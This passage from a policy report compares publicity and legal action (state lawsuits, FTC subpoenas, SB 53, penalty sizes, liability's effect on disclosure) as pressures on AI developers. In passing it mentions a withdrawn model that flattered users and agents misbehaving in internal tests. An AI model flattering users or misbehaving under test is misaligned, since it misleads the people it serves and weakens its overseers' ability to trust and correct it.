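California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. It may have chosen them partly because SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa added a separate claim to its own suit about OpenAI's testing of agents.

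#### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked OpenAI, Meta and others for information about children and chatbots. A year later, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a broader inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

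Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models, which companies rarely say about a critical outside evaluation. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC had not announced a finding against either company.

### Publicity and legal pressure compared

| | Publicity | Legal pressure |
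|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, if the fault is embarrassing enough | Days or weeks for a threat, months or years for a ruling |
| Coverage | Any fault that outsiders can find, mostly at famous companies | Only what a law covers, but at obscure companies too |
| Access to private records | Only what the developer allows | Subpoenas and binding requests |
| Penalty | Lost customers and reputation, hard to predict | Fines, damages and court orders |
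| Checking a fix | Open to anyone, but rarely done well | Officials can insist on it, but often don't |
| Persistence | Weeks, unless someone tests again | Until the case ends or the law changes |

Legal action can be much slower than a developer's own response. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model three days after releasing it. Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok more than ten months after the images had caused an international scandal. Ofcom says its investigations typically take months, partly because it has to show a company its provisional findings and hear the reply before it decides. Threats work faster than rulings, however. X had already restricted Grok twice by the time Ofcom sent it legally binding requests for information, the week after opening its investigation.

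Readers care most about faults in products they know, but regulators can also act on lesser-known ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered four providers of AI companions, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, to describe in detail how they protected children. The last three have little public reputation to protect, and bad press might even bring them customers.

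State officials can subpoena a developer's records, while an outside evaluator has to negotiate for them and may have to let the developer redact the results. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the company's incidents. Officials can also ask for records informally. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand by 15 states, which carries more weight than a researcher's letter because any of the states could follow it with a subpoena.

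Maximum legal penalties vary widely. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court might count thousands of violations. With two defendants, as in the state's suit against two OpenAI entities, penalties would reach $600 million at 120,000 violations. The total can therefore depend more on how a court counts violations than on the amount set in the law.

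Large penalties deter a company only if it expects to survive long enough to pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of its staff. The group expects the technology to remain in use.

**Checking a fix.** Oregon wants a court to order safety alerts that work as promised. The order would need to specify who tests the alerts, how often, and what result is required. None of the four laws requires a company to repeat an outsider's test after fixing a fault. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports on new models, but the company chooses the tests, so a state could receive all the required reports every few months and still not know whether a particular fault remained.

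**Persistence.** News coverage of Grok's images had largely faded when the two states sued. A law also stays in force after news coverage fades. But attorneys general are mostly elected and have many possible cases to choose from, so public attention affects which ones they pursue. Their views can also change. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the Raine lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued the company over its agents.

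### The arguments on each side

People who favor publicity over legislation can cite harms that legislators did not foresee. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model that flattered its users after they complained. No American statute dealt with such a chatbot, and one drafted that week would have taken months to pass. Legislators also have to define what they regulate, and their definitions become outdated. Less than three years after Britain passed its Online Safety Act, Ofcom had to explain which chatbots the act did not cover.

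Officials may also lack the skill to judge a powerful model. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments having the expertise and agility needed. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. A company that passes a compulsory but undemanding test can advertise the result, which may leave customers worse informed than before.

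Supporters of regulation reply that publicity works only on companies that care about bad publicity. xAI answered reporters with an automatic insult. Even OpenAI, which does respond to criticism, did not reply to 19 of CCDH's 20 reports of harmful answers. Companies can also easily reverse voluntary improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an estimate that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

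The best argument for using laws and lawsuits to address the most dangerous faults is probably that outsiders can't see the evidence. Anyone can ask a chatbot about diets, but people outside a company can't see an agent misbehave during an internal test, and they can't publicize a fault they don't know about.

Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and argues that, under a duty of care, OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals before it launched ChatGPT for Teens. This is plausible, since an outside group found them with 201 prompts and ordinary accounts. But a duty to test would not have been enough without a standard for the results. OpenAI might have run a similar test, seen that three-quarters of the answers offered some resource, and decided this was reasonable.

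### Whether liability makes companies say less

Legal pressure could also lead developers to disclose less. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's own reports, and the eight states that sued in October quoted its admissions about Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to disclose fewer incidents and make vaguer promises, since a company that has never claimed to protect children is harder to accuse of misleading their parents.

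The usual reply to this objection, correct but incomplete, is that these suits punish false reassurance, which an honest account of a fault does not give. California, for example, compared 80 incidents with 27 to complain of too little disclosure. But a company can also avoid making false statements by saying nothing. The objection is much weaker only where the law also requires disclosure, because silence is then risky too.

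California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, exempts those reports from public records requests, and protects statements about catastrophic risk that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty.

These protections don't cover everything worth knowing. Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed an incident, an embarrassing detail that outsiders would probably never have found. Admissions like that are the most likely to disappear if companies come to expect a lawsuit after each one. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting penalties for faults that a company promptly reports and repairs, while keeping them for faults it hides.

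### Tests as evidence, and enforcement as a reason to read them

The two kinds of pressure already depend on each other. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state's suit accuses OpenAI of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". A published test is an external warning, and its date can help show when a company should have known about a danger. That gives a developer a reason to take the next report seriously even if few newspapers cover it.

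Some evaluators now design their tests around legislation. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested chatbots in English and French against the categories of harm in a Canadian bill, C-34. Across 420 multi-step attempts to get harmful answers, the success rate ranged from under 2% on the most resistant chatbot to about two-thirds on the most permissive. A regulator could use such results more easily than a score based on a campaign group's own definition of harm.

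The researchers left out one of the bill's seven categories, the sexual exploitation of children, because the material is illegal. Only a government can authorise particular testers to handle it, and until one does, outsiders can't safely test image generators for some of the worst material they can produce.

Evidence also has to meet a higher standard in court than in a news story. OpenAI's lawyers could challenge the 53% figure in *Fake Friend* more easily than the transcripts from the teenagers' accounts. An evaluator who expects to go to court would keep every conversation, record the date and type of account, and set the scoring rules before seeing any answers, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with its crisis prompts. With those records, a court could order a retest.
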